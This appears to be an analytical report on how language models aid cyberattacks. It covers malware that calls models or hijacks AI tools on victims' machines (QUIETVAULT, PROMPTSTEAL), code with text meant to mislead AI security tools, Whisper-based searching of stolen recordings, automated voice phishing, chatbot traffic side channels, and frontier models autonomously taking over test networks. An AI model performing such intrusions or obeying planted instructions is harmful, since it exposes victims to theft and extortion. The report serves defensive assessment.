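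For the decisions that a person would otherwise make, 12 seconds is quick. The prototype started encrypting files about 75 seconds into the run. CrowdStrike's average criminal took 29 minutes to get beyond the first foothold, and in that time a model taking 12 seconds per step could take 145 steps. MalwareTech is right that models are slow compared with ordinary programs, but in the parts of an attack that still need a human operator, the fairer comparison is with the operator. (The prototype had an easy job, though. Its test machines held only 200 to 500 files each, and it didn't try to spread or gain higher privileges.)

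### Dependence on a provider

A program that uses a remote model has to contact it, and defenders can see the connection. In *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro says that a call to Google's Gemini would be a distinct signal on a network where nobody uses Gemini. The signal is much weaker at a company whose staff use Gemini all day. Traffic volume doesn't help defenders much either, because the prototype's traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes a second. Raz and colleagues and Recorded Future both recommend restricting which AI services a network's computers may contact.

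The provider also sees what the attacker types. MuddyWater, an Iranian state-backed group, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the exposed details helped Google disrupt the campaign.

The model's provider can also cut the attacker off. Google disabled the accounts behind one malicious program that depended on Gemini, which Sancho said had already made new infections ineffective. Ordinary malware has a similar weakness if it relies on a control server, which the authorities can seize. A remote model adds another point of failure, run by a company that is looking for abuse.

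Attackers can get around these controls. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a group linked to China that got useful answers from Gemini after changing its cover story. The controls also don't apply to an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately. The best of those models need a very expensive machine, but the 120-billion-parameter model in the New York tests ran on two graphics chips with 45 gigabytes of memory each, so an attacker who is content with a model of that size doesn't need a provider.

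### Malicious software that calls a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had started to use malicious software that uses AI while it runs. It listed five families (groups of closely related programs).

| Family | Model used during the attack | What the model was for | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on a hosting service | Producing commands to collect documents and system information | Seen in operations |
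| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Looking for more secrets to steal | Seen in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | None described; it contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | – | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Rewriting the program's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Remote language model | Writing attack code during the run | Experimental |

PROMPTLOCK was the New York prototype. The security company ESET had initially mistaken it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Only two of the five families had called a model in a real attack. The other three were PROMPTLOCK, FRUITSHELL and the unfinished PROMPTFLUX.

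APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But the model's contribution was modest, because a competent programmer could have written the commands for copying documents directly into the program. Those commands would have kept working even if the service hosting the model had blocked the account used to query it.

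PROMPTFLUX achieved even less, since Google found that it couldn't yet compromise a device or network and that its author had switched off its self-update function. Google still thought the design showed where attackers were heading. In comments reported by The Hacker News (2025), Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech) harshly criticized the author's assumption that Gemini would simply know how to defeat antivirus software. He also objected that nothing in the program ensured a new version would differ from the old one or even work.

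Having a model write code during an attack could help the attacker evade antivirus programs, which often look for known code. Raz and colleagues found that their prototype never produced exactly the same code twice. But defenders can also look at what a program does, and a program that steals documents has to open them, whoever wrote the code. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O’Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners easily detected PROMPTLOCK. This is less reassuring than he made it sound, because well over half may have missed it. More than half detected QUIETVAULT.

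The 2026 findings available so far vary in quality, but most describe unimpressive uses of models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two programs that called models. According to Securitricks' summary of the work, *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), the model calls in one program didn't function at all, and the researchers called them "AI theater". The other program used a model to judge whether the computer it had reached was a safe place to continue the attack.

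Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers, and the company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. However, the customer data stop in June 2025, and the report doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Some had AI-written code or had arrived with AI-themed bait. Malware that called a model was evidently rare on those computers in early 2025, but the figures don't show how well it would have worked or how common it became later.

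In *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), an interview published by their employer, Expel, Hutchins and his colleague Aaron Walton argue that AI-generated malware is real but detectable, and that unskilled attackers get poor results from it. They may well be right, but much of the published scepticism goes back to Hutchins, including that of another expert whom O'Flaherty quotes, so these are not independent opinions. Better evidence for scepticism is that Google also described PROMPTFLUX as unfinished, even though it had good reason to present its discovery as important.

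### Which mistakes matter

The best measurements of how often a model fails in a real attack come from QUIETVAULT. In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, in a public software library. The malicious code, QUIETVAULT, stole passwords and access keys by ordinary means, and also prompted any AI tools on the victim's computer to search for interesting files.

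Wiz, a security company that helped the victims, reports in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that about half of them had a suitable AI tool. Anthropic's Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests it received, and default restrictions blocked almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts. Many searches covered only the Nx folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI part of the attack stole data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files it stole contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, whereas the attack as a whole exposed over 2,000.

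These failures barely set the attacker back, because the victims supplied the AI tools and the ordinary code was already stealing the most useful secrets. When victims are separate from one another, a failure with one usually doesn't affect the attacks on the others, so an attack that fails on three-quarters of them can still be worthwhile.

Inside a single network, one mistake can ruin everything that came before it. Suppose each action has a chance p of setting off an alarm that ends the intrusion. The chance of completing k actions is then

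(1 − p)^k

If each action has a 1% chance of raising an alarm (p) and the intruder takes 100 actions (k), the intruder gets through only 37% of the time. The formula is too simple, since defenders ignore many alarms and some actions are far riskier than others. It also applies to human intruders, so models are at a disadvantage only to the extent that they make more conspicuous moves than a person would. The UK finding is that current AI-run attacks are noisy.

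Messages to a victim's contacts can also expose the whole attack. Carlini and colleagues note that a contact who recognizes a message as fraudulent may warn the person whose computer sent it. An unconvincing message to a stranger carries much less risk.

The errors in the New York tests varied widely in seriousness. The smaller model correctly identified 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%, which is probably enough for extortion. The larger model often refused to extract the files' contents, succeeding in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of victim, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller model. In one run that the researchers followed closely, the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files despite the refusal, but left a less personal ransom note.

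The smaller model's encryption was a more serious problem. Its code appeared to work in eight runs but followed the cipher's specification in only one. An attacker could allow for most of the errors when decrypting the files. In rare cases, though, an error could weaken the encryption enough that the victim might not have to pay, or make the files impossible to recover. Later victims will presumably be less willing to pay a gang that regularly fails to restore files after payment. The larger model always got the encryption right, so an attacker might need it for that step and prefer the smaller model for another.

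### Keeping the model outside

Human intruders work from outside the victim's network and send commands through a remote-control channel. A model can take the intruder's place. Software inside the network reports what it finds to the model, which decides what to do and only has to send back the decision. The New York prototype worked in much the same way, with a 10-megabyte program following instructions from a model thousands of times its size.

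Carlini and colleagues tested how much a model could do from outside the network. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five web servers, each running different software, and had it change the login code so that the attacker would receive users' passwords. It made a working change on all five at the first attempt, but failed to restart one of the servers. Any reasonably skilled programmer could do this on one server, but it had been hard to write a single program that could do it on many different kinds. The model did it with the same instructions each time. The researchers expected that a remote model could similarly explore cameras and other small devices, which can't hold a large model themselves, but they didn't test this.

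In attacks like these, the objection about model size applies to the attacker's server, not the victim's computer. The attacker still needs a working connection, as a human intruder would, and defenders who find and cut it also stop the model. Private data may also have to leave the network before the model can read it. Carlini and colleagues argue that preventing attackers from running models on victims' devices would therefore slow the attackers down and make them easier to detect. This matters most for attacks that involve reading everything a person has written, and less for ransomware gangs, many of which already copy files out of the network so they can threaten to publish them.

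The size limit remains a serious obstacle for software that has to work alone. Some industrial and military networks have no internet connection, and a program that loses its connection halfway through an attack can't use a remote model to choose its next step. A worm that waited 12 seconds for a decision on each machine also couldn't spread as fast as SQL Slammer, which doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. The infected machines would have to share the model, too. If 1,000 of them each needed 12 seconds of processing and the model could serve ten at a time, the last would wait about 20 minutes.

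Most ransomware crews and spies don't need software that works alone, because they already control their intrusions remotely. The programs that disappointed researchers in 2025, such as PROMPTFLUX, called models from inside the victim's computer, which is an awkward way to use them. In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had not seen state-backed groups achieve breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the threat. By November, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying frameworks that direct several AI agents. These frameworks can run on the attacker's own machines, so PROMPTFLUX's failures are a poor guide to how well they will work.

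## What Whisper-scale models add

A model the size of Whisper avoids nearly all the difficulties of using large models inside a network and costs almost nothing to run, but it does only one narrow job. Most of the evidence concerns speech, either searching stolen recordings or making fraudulent phone calls. Small models can also help an eavesdropper guess what people are asking a chatbot, even though the traffic is encrypted.

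### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. It first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how strong each pitch is at each moment. Radford and colleagues used 80 bands of pitch and took a new reading every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of speech becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

The first half of the model, the encoder, condenses the columns to 1,500 and computes how the sounds relate to each other. The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, based on the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. Its first tokens identify the language and whether the task is to transcribe the speech or translate it into English.

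Because Whisper's decoder predicts text, it can often work out an unclear word from the words around it, but it can also write things that nobody said. *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, OpenAI's documentation for a faster version of the model, suggests that this happens because Whisper combines predicting the next word with transcribing the sound. An attacker looking for blackmail material would have to check that a damaging sentence in the transcript was also in the recording.

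About two-thirds of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio was English speech with English transcripts. Another 117,000 hours covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 hours paired foreign speech with English translations. Radford and colleagues found that the error rate for a language halved with every sixteenfold increase in its training data, so the model is much less useful against victims who speak a language with little transcribed audio online. OpenAI trained later versions on more than 5 million hours.

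The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table compares the largest Whisper model with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier open model that did equally well on clearly read audiobooks.

| Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clearly read | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
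| Telephone conversations (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

The comparison slightly favors Whisper, because the wav2vec model learned to transcribe from audiobooks alone. Still, Whisper made about half as many mistakes on the kinds of recordings an intruder might steal. It does badly with a distant microphone, so audio from a hijacked laptop at the far end of a meeting room would produce a poor transcript.

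Commercial services could already transcribe speech well in 2022. Whisper did about as well as four of them on long recordings, and on a set of 25 recordings it came within about a percentage point of professional transcribers. The main change for an attacker was therefore that good transcription became free and private.

The smallest Whisper model uses about 273 megabytes of memory while running, and the largest about 3.9 gigabytes, according to the documentation Debian distributes with whisper.cpp, a free program for running the models. The program doesn't need a graphics card and works offline on an iPhone 13. OpenAI's own software needs 10 gigabytes of graphics memory for the largest model and 6 for the faster version, according to Willison's *whisper large v3 turbo model*.

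Some newer speech recognisers are smaller still. *Earlybird* (Mahendrakar, 2026) describes a 16.8-megabyte English recogniser with 29 million parameters. On a single processor thread, it runs about twice as fast as people speak. It is about as accurate as the smallest Whisper model, but it performs badly with background chatter. In one noisy test it got 32% of words wrong, compared with 8.9% for the second-smallest Whisper model.

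### Searching stolen recordings

Carlini and colleagues tested how well a model could search recorded speech, using phone calls and meetings from Enron. There were 680 files with an average length of 121.5 seconds:

680 × 121.5 seconds = 82,620 seconds, or about 23 hours

They had an experimental version of Google's Gemini transcribe each file and rate it for incriminating content. Gemini is a large multimodal model, meaning it accepts sound and images as well as text. The run cost up to $15, or about 65 cents per hour of sound. Paying a person $15 an hour to listen to everything would have cost about $345.

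Gemini found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company and a handful of comments about illegal acts and secret codes or card numbers. In one of the discussions, a caller asks staff to invent a reason for a shutdown and says he doesn't want it scheduled in advance. The published excerpt never mentions fraud or anything illegal, so a search for suspicious words could easily have missed it. Carlini and colleagues didn't report how many incriminating discussions Gemini missed.

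Transcribing the same recordings locally would cost far less. In a test by its developers, *faster-whisper*, another free program for running Whisper, transcribed 13 minutes of audio in 2 minutes and 4 seconds on eight threads of a server processor, using less than a gigabyte of memory. At that speed, transcribing the Enron recordings would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes. If the computer draws 200 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 15 cents, or about 0.65 cents per hour of audio, a hundredth of what Gemini cost.

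A data-centre chip is much faster. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 speech recognisers on the same Nvidia A100 chip. As of March 2026, the largest Whisper model transcribed long recordings 68.6 times faster than real time and got 11.2% of words wrong. At that speed, it would finish the Enron files in about 20 minutes. Nvidia's Parakeet, with 600 million parameters, was about 15 times faster than Whisper and slightly more accurate, with 10.7% of words wrong. Whisper is no longer the best model of its size, and transcription now takes less computing time than it did when Whisper was released.

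The attacker still has to work out which conversations matter, though. The $15 for Gemini covered that judgement as well as the transcription, so the 15 cents covers only part of the same job. The attacker could search the transcripts for particular words, which costs almost nothing, or give them to a large language model.

Carlini and colleagues' work on scanned documents suggests that the word search would miss a lot. They used a large model to look for American social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, and it found 708 genuine ones. An ordinary text-recognition program copied only 369 numbers correctly. A standard search tool then picked out 142, because it relies on nearby words such as "social security number", which the text-recognition program had often garbled or moved. Speech recognition differs from reading bad scans, but a search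 of transcripts would have the same problem whenever the recogniser got the important words wrong.

Card numbers show how quickly errors add up. If each of a card's 16 digits had the 13.8% error rate that Whisper showed on the Switchboard calls, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting the whole number right would be

(1 − 0.138)^16 = 9%

Digits are probably easier to recognise than most words, so the real figure should be higher. An attacker can also tolerate many such errors, because the transcript only has to show where somebody reads out a card number. The attacker can then listen to that part of the recording.

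Giving the transcripts to a large language model would deal with conversations that contain no obvious keywords, and would be cheaper than giving it the audio. Each Enron file took up an average of 4,755 input tokens as audio. At 150 words a minute, two minutes of speech comes to about 300 words, or 400 tokens, which is less than a tenth as many. Including the instructions would raise the total somewhat.

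The saving is trivial for 23 hours of recordings but substantial for a large archive. Suppose an intruder steals a year of recordings from a call centre where 100 people each spend five hours a day on the phone, 250 days a year, for a total of 125,000 hours. At 65 cents per hour of audio, searching the recordings with the 2025 version of Gemini would cost over $80,000. Transcribing them on an A100 would take 125 hours with Parakeet or about 1,800 with Whisper, which comes to $250 or $3,600 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. The transcripts would contain about 1.5 billion tokens. Reading them with DeepSeek V4-Pro at its standard price in May 2026 would cost around $650, plus a little for the answers, bringing the total to roughly $900 to $4,300.

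Current multimodal models are probably cheaper than the 2025 Gemini, so the true saving may be smaller. But for archives like this one, using a Whisper-scale model could make an otherwise unprofitable search profitable. It wouldn't make that difference for most thefts, because 23 hours of recordings cost only $15 to search anyway, and many victims have no archive of recorded speech.

OpenAI said much the same about surveillance. It acknowledged that Whisper could help people expand it by making transcription affordable, but expected that transcription costs weren't what limited such projects. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down the risk of its own release. The argument is still persuasive for states, since a government that can tap phones could already pay for transcription. It is weaker for criminals who have stolen a large archive of recordings and don't want to upload it to a commercial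 service.

### Automated telephone fraud

Fraudsters can send millions of phishing emails automatically, but voice phishing, or "vishing", has traditionally needed a person on the line. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho et al., 2024) tested whether a program could make the calls instead. Its system transcribed the victim's speech with Google's commercial speech recogniser rather than Whisper, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write a reply, and turned the reply into speech.

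The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant got a sheet of company information, some of it confidential, and then received three calls. Two were harmless. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number or the secretary's password or social security number. The participants didn't know that the callers were programs.

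In total, 124 participants (52%) disclosed the information. The rate depended heavily on the instructions. Among the 60 who were told only to behave professionally, 46 disclosed it. The number fell to 35 in the group given a general reminder about confidential information, and to 23 when the reminder included examples. In the last group, 20 of the 60 disclosed it even though they had been told that the company had already suffered fraud by phone. Across all groups, 48 of the participants who withheld the information put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email.

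The participants had no real secrets to protect, and people paid to play a helpful secretary may be unusually helpful. The researchers warned against applying the rates directly to real life. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the program was better or worse than an ordinary fraudster. It did show that the program didn't have to pass for a human. When the researchers told the participants that the callers had been AI, 82% said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges.

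An attack call cost 38.5 cents on average. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per success of

- $0.385 ÷ 0.77 = $0.50 for the participants with the least warning
- $0.385 ÷ 0.33 = about $1.16 for those with the most

If only one real call in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost $38.50. The calls also weren't especially cheap compared with human labour. The average call lasted 109 seconds, which would cost 46 cents in wages for a caller earning $15 an hour but only 9 cents for one earning $3. A fraudulent call centre in a poor country might therefore have lost money by switching to the 2024 system. The program's advantage was that it could make many calls at once without anyone having to recruit or supervise callers.

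Replacing Google's speech recogniser with a free Whisper-scale model would have saved only 1.1 cents per call, or 2.9% of the cost. Generating the voice was the expensive part, at 27.7 cents. Small open models can do that too, and Mahendrakar used one called Kokoro to make training recordings. Running both speech recognition and voice generation locally would reduce the cost of a call to about 10 cents, not counting the computer.

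The cheaper voice might also be less convincing. Figueiredo and colleagues found that participants who thought the voice sounded more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose the information, although the correlation was weak (0.195). If the success rate drops far enough, an attacker could lose more than the 28 cents saved on the voice.

Better speech recognition could help with the pauses and interruptions that participants complained about. The program often started talking when someone paused while spelling a password or reading a long number, and the password calls where this happened failed more often. It was also slow to reply, taking more than two seconds on average in a quarter of the calls.

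Recognisers have become faster since then. Mahendrakar measured when each word first appeared correctly in the transcript and stayed there. For clearly read audiobooks, the typical word appeared 270 milliseconds after the speaker finished saying it with the released model he started from, and 90 milliseconds before with his modified version. Saving about a third of a second would make a two-second pause less noticeable, but most of the delay would remain unless the other parts also got faster. It also doesn't solve the harder problem of knowing when somebody has finished speaking.

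The success rates reflect the technology of 2024, and both language models and synthetic voices have improved a great deal since. Most of that improvement has little to do with small speech recognisers. In this kind of fraud, the recogniser only transcribes what the target says, while the large language model generates the replies, including responses to suspicion.

### Guessing the topic of encrypted conversations

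A side channel leaks information through the size or timing of encrypted traffic, even when nobody breaks the encryption. Chatbots have one because they usually send an answer while still writing it. If the service sends each token separately, an eavesdropper can work out each token's length from the size of the encrypted message, because encryption hides the letters but adds a fixed amount to the length.

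For example, the answer "Yes, it is legal" might consist of tokens with 3, 1, 3, 3 and 6 characters, counting the spaces. Many other sentences have the same pattern. To choose between them, the eavesdropper needs to know which sentences a chatbot is likely to write, and a language model can supply that knowledge. Microsoft describes a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that recovered the token lengths and could in many cases reconstruct the answer from them.

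Some services send several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths. *Whisper Leak* (Microsoft, 2025) showed that an eavesdropper could still often identify the topic of the user's question from the sizes and timing of the messages. Despite its name, the attack is unrelated to the Whisper speech recogniser.

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They sent the questions to each chatbot service, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to tell the money-laundering conversations from the others. They used 80 of the 100 versions to train and tune the classifiers and kept 20 for testing.

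For many of the chatbots, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it catches with the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic. This is different from classifying 98% of conversations correctly. For a harder case, with one target conversation among 10,000, Microsoft projected that the eavesdropper could catch 5% to 50% of the target conversations for many chatbots without any false alarms.

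The projection is less certain than it sounds. When a test produces no false alarms in n attempts, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as test cases, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce between two and three false alarms and, on average, at most half a genuine hit, or 5 to 50 false alarms for each target conversation caught. Microsoft cautioned that its estimates depended on limited data. A government watching for dissidents might accept many false alarms, which would harm the people it wrongly suspected.

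The test may also have been too easy. The target questions came from a language model and the others from people on a website, and probably few of the others were about similar legal matters. A classifier could do well by recognising the rhythm of a cautious legal answer, without being able to tell money laundering from tax avoidance. A fairer test would include many questions on similar topics. On the other hand, Microsoft found that the attack on one chatbot kept improving with more data, and an eavesdropper could also combine several conversations by the same person.

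This job may not need a language model, even a small one. One of the three classifiers was based on DistilBERT, a language model with tens of millions of parameters. Another was LightGBM, which combines many simple decision trees and isn't a language model. The scores above 98% were for whichever method did best on each chatbot, so they don't show that the language model beat the decision trees. Another attack that Microsoft describes needs only ordinary statistics. It uses just the total number of tokens in an answer, which can reveal, for example, which language a text is being translated into.

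The case for a language model is stronger when the eavesdropper wants to reconstruct the actual words, as Weiss and colleagues did. Decision trees can sort traffic into categories but can't propose sentences that fit a pattern of lengths.

Chatbot providers can remove much of the leak. OpenAI, followed by Microsoft, added random text of varying length to each part of the answer, and Mistral introduced something similar. Microsoft tested the change on Azure and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk there. xAI also deployed protections. The extra text obscures the lengths in the traffic itself, so an eavesdropper can't easily make up for it with a larger classifier. Users of an unprotected service can turn off streaming, or use a VPN to hide the traffic from others on the same Wi-Fi.

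### Which parts of an attack change

Small models help mostly at the beginning and end of an intrusion. Whisper Leak lets an attacker learn about a target, but it requires access to the target's traffic, for example through an internet provider or a shared Wi-Fi network. That suits a state better than a criminal gang. Telephone fraud can provide a way in, but the small models only handle the sound. Once the intruder has stolen recordings, small models can help search them, which affects the profit per victim more than the chance of getting in.

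None of these experiments used a Whisper-scale model to find a vulnerability, write an exploit, or decide what to do next inside a network. Those tasks require understanding unfamiliar code or reacting to the output of the last command, which speech recognisers and traffic classifiers can't do. Small models therefore change the human-operated part of an intrusion very little.

Criminal groups that already steal large amounts of data probably gain the most. They could search recordings that used to be too tedious to listen to, and a threat to publish one embarrassing phone call may be more persuasive than a threat to publish 500 gigabytes of miscellaneous files. Novices can run Whisper just as easily, but they would first have to obtain recordings to transcribe.

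We would struggle to know if criminals were already doing this, because no provider monitors a speech recogniser that runs on a criminal's own laptop. The download page for the faster version of Whisper showed about 7.8 million downloads in one month, and nearly all of those users presumably wanted to transcribe a meeting or a podcast.

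## What large models achieve in test networks

In tests, large models can now work their way through a whole network, which small models can't do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a carefully secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with no human help. But no security team was watching the network and no human attacker was using the model, so the test doesn't show how much more harm anybody could do with it.

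### Short tasks and whole networks

Evaluators mostly use two kinds of test. The first is the short task, often called a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests one skill, such as finding the flaw in a program. AISI grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its set of 70 includes 25 tasks at the apprentice level (one to three years in security) and 19 at the practitioner level (three to ten years), which fall between novice and expert.

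Those grades describe people, and models don't always find the same things hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how two OpenAI models did at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If the labels measured difficulty for a model, the scores should fall at each level, and they don't. (Neither model solved anything in the top category, "Elite".)

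The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which it compared open-weight and closed models. It has about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

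A range is much less forgiving than a set of short tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability q, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing The Last Ones is then

q^32

A model that gets 90% of steps right finishes about 3% of the time. It would have to get 96.3% right to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60%. The formula underestimates how often a model finishes, because an agent can often go back and try something else. But it suggests that a modest improvement on each step can take a model from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time.

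### The jump in April 2026

The best public models of early 2026 could complete only part of the attack. Given up to 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 reached at least step 11 on average. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched it up to that step and then stalled, having completed a third of the steps and stolen nothing from the database.

In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got through all 32 steps, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to gentic.news. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later did better still and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. The table also includes results from Zero Energy, the harder range AISI used in November.

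| Model | Range | Complete attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | None | About $85 per full run |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
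| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar success rates. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time, so even the improvement from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. The change from no complete attacks by any model to several by two models is much harder to explain by luck.

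Scores on the short tasks improved less dramatically over the same period. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. This is roughly what one would expect if the models were improving fairly steadily and the range counted only attacks that completed all 32 steps. The jump in completed attacks may therefore exaggerate the improvement in underlying ability, but it still matters to defenders because attackers care about completing attacks.

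### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest of them. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research, and the attacker's goal is administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak route for the models to find, so a model had to discover a route that the designers didn't know about.

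The network was also better protected than The Last Ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists separate account systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network.

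AISI gave the models only the objective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours, and the newer model cut both time and cost by about 60%. Headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that is far better than anything AISI had reported for The Last Ones in April.

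AISI seems to have been most surprised by the models' methods. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its test networks before. This weakens the idea that a company is safe once it has closed the routes its own experts know about. It doesn't clearly contradict the NCSC's forecast that AI would improve existing methods, because a model can find an unknown route through one network without inventing a new kind of attack.

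Several features of the test made it easier than a real intrusion. The most important was a configuration error that, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore evidence about what happens after a break-in, but only weak evidence about breaking in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

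AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, says AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The software was at least two months out of date by then, because it was missing any security fixes issued from September onwards. That delay isn't unusually careless, given how slowly the organisations in Verizon's data fixed even weaknesses that attackers were already using.

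Other features made the test harder than a real attack, or at least different from one. The models had no internet access. The network had no employees to trick, no cloud services, and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. Real networks are usually larger, which gives an intruder more ways in but also more to search through.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a solution until 2027. That expectation is a better measure of the surprise than some reports' comparison of the five months with the five-hour attack, because building a range and attacking it are different tasks.

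If a model always passes a test, the test can't show how much harder a network the model could handle. This is one reason AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The results could also improve with better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human giving directions.

### What a doubling time measures

Ranges get solved and replaced, so their scores don't make a good long-term record. For that, evaluators estimate a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. They give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve such as

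chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Evaluators then compare h for models released at different dates. If it doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m ÷ D) over m months.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applies this method, which the AI evaluator METR had used for other kinds of work, to five sets of security tasks that take a person anywhere from less than a minute to many hours. It finds that the task length horizon doubles about every five months, or grows 5.3-fold in a year. If it doubled every eight months, it would grow only 2.8-fold, so forecasts for next year's models vary widely with small differences in the estimated doubling time.

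AISI publishes its own time horizons, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. AISI acknowledges that this limit makes the models look worse than they are. Without it, the latest models succeed at nearly every task in the set, so there is no task length at which they fail half the time. The limit makes the measurement possible and lets AISI compare old models with new ones, but the resulting time horizon is a poor guide to what an attacker with a few hundred dollars could achieve.

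Published figures therefore differ for reasons other than error. AISI notes that the choice of budget limit now matters, whereas until recently a bigger budget rarely changed a model's score much. Evaluators also test different versions of the same model, as with the two Mythos Preview results, and they count progress differently. AISI counts the individual steps of The Last Ones, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones, so "halfway" could mean half the steps or half the milestones.

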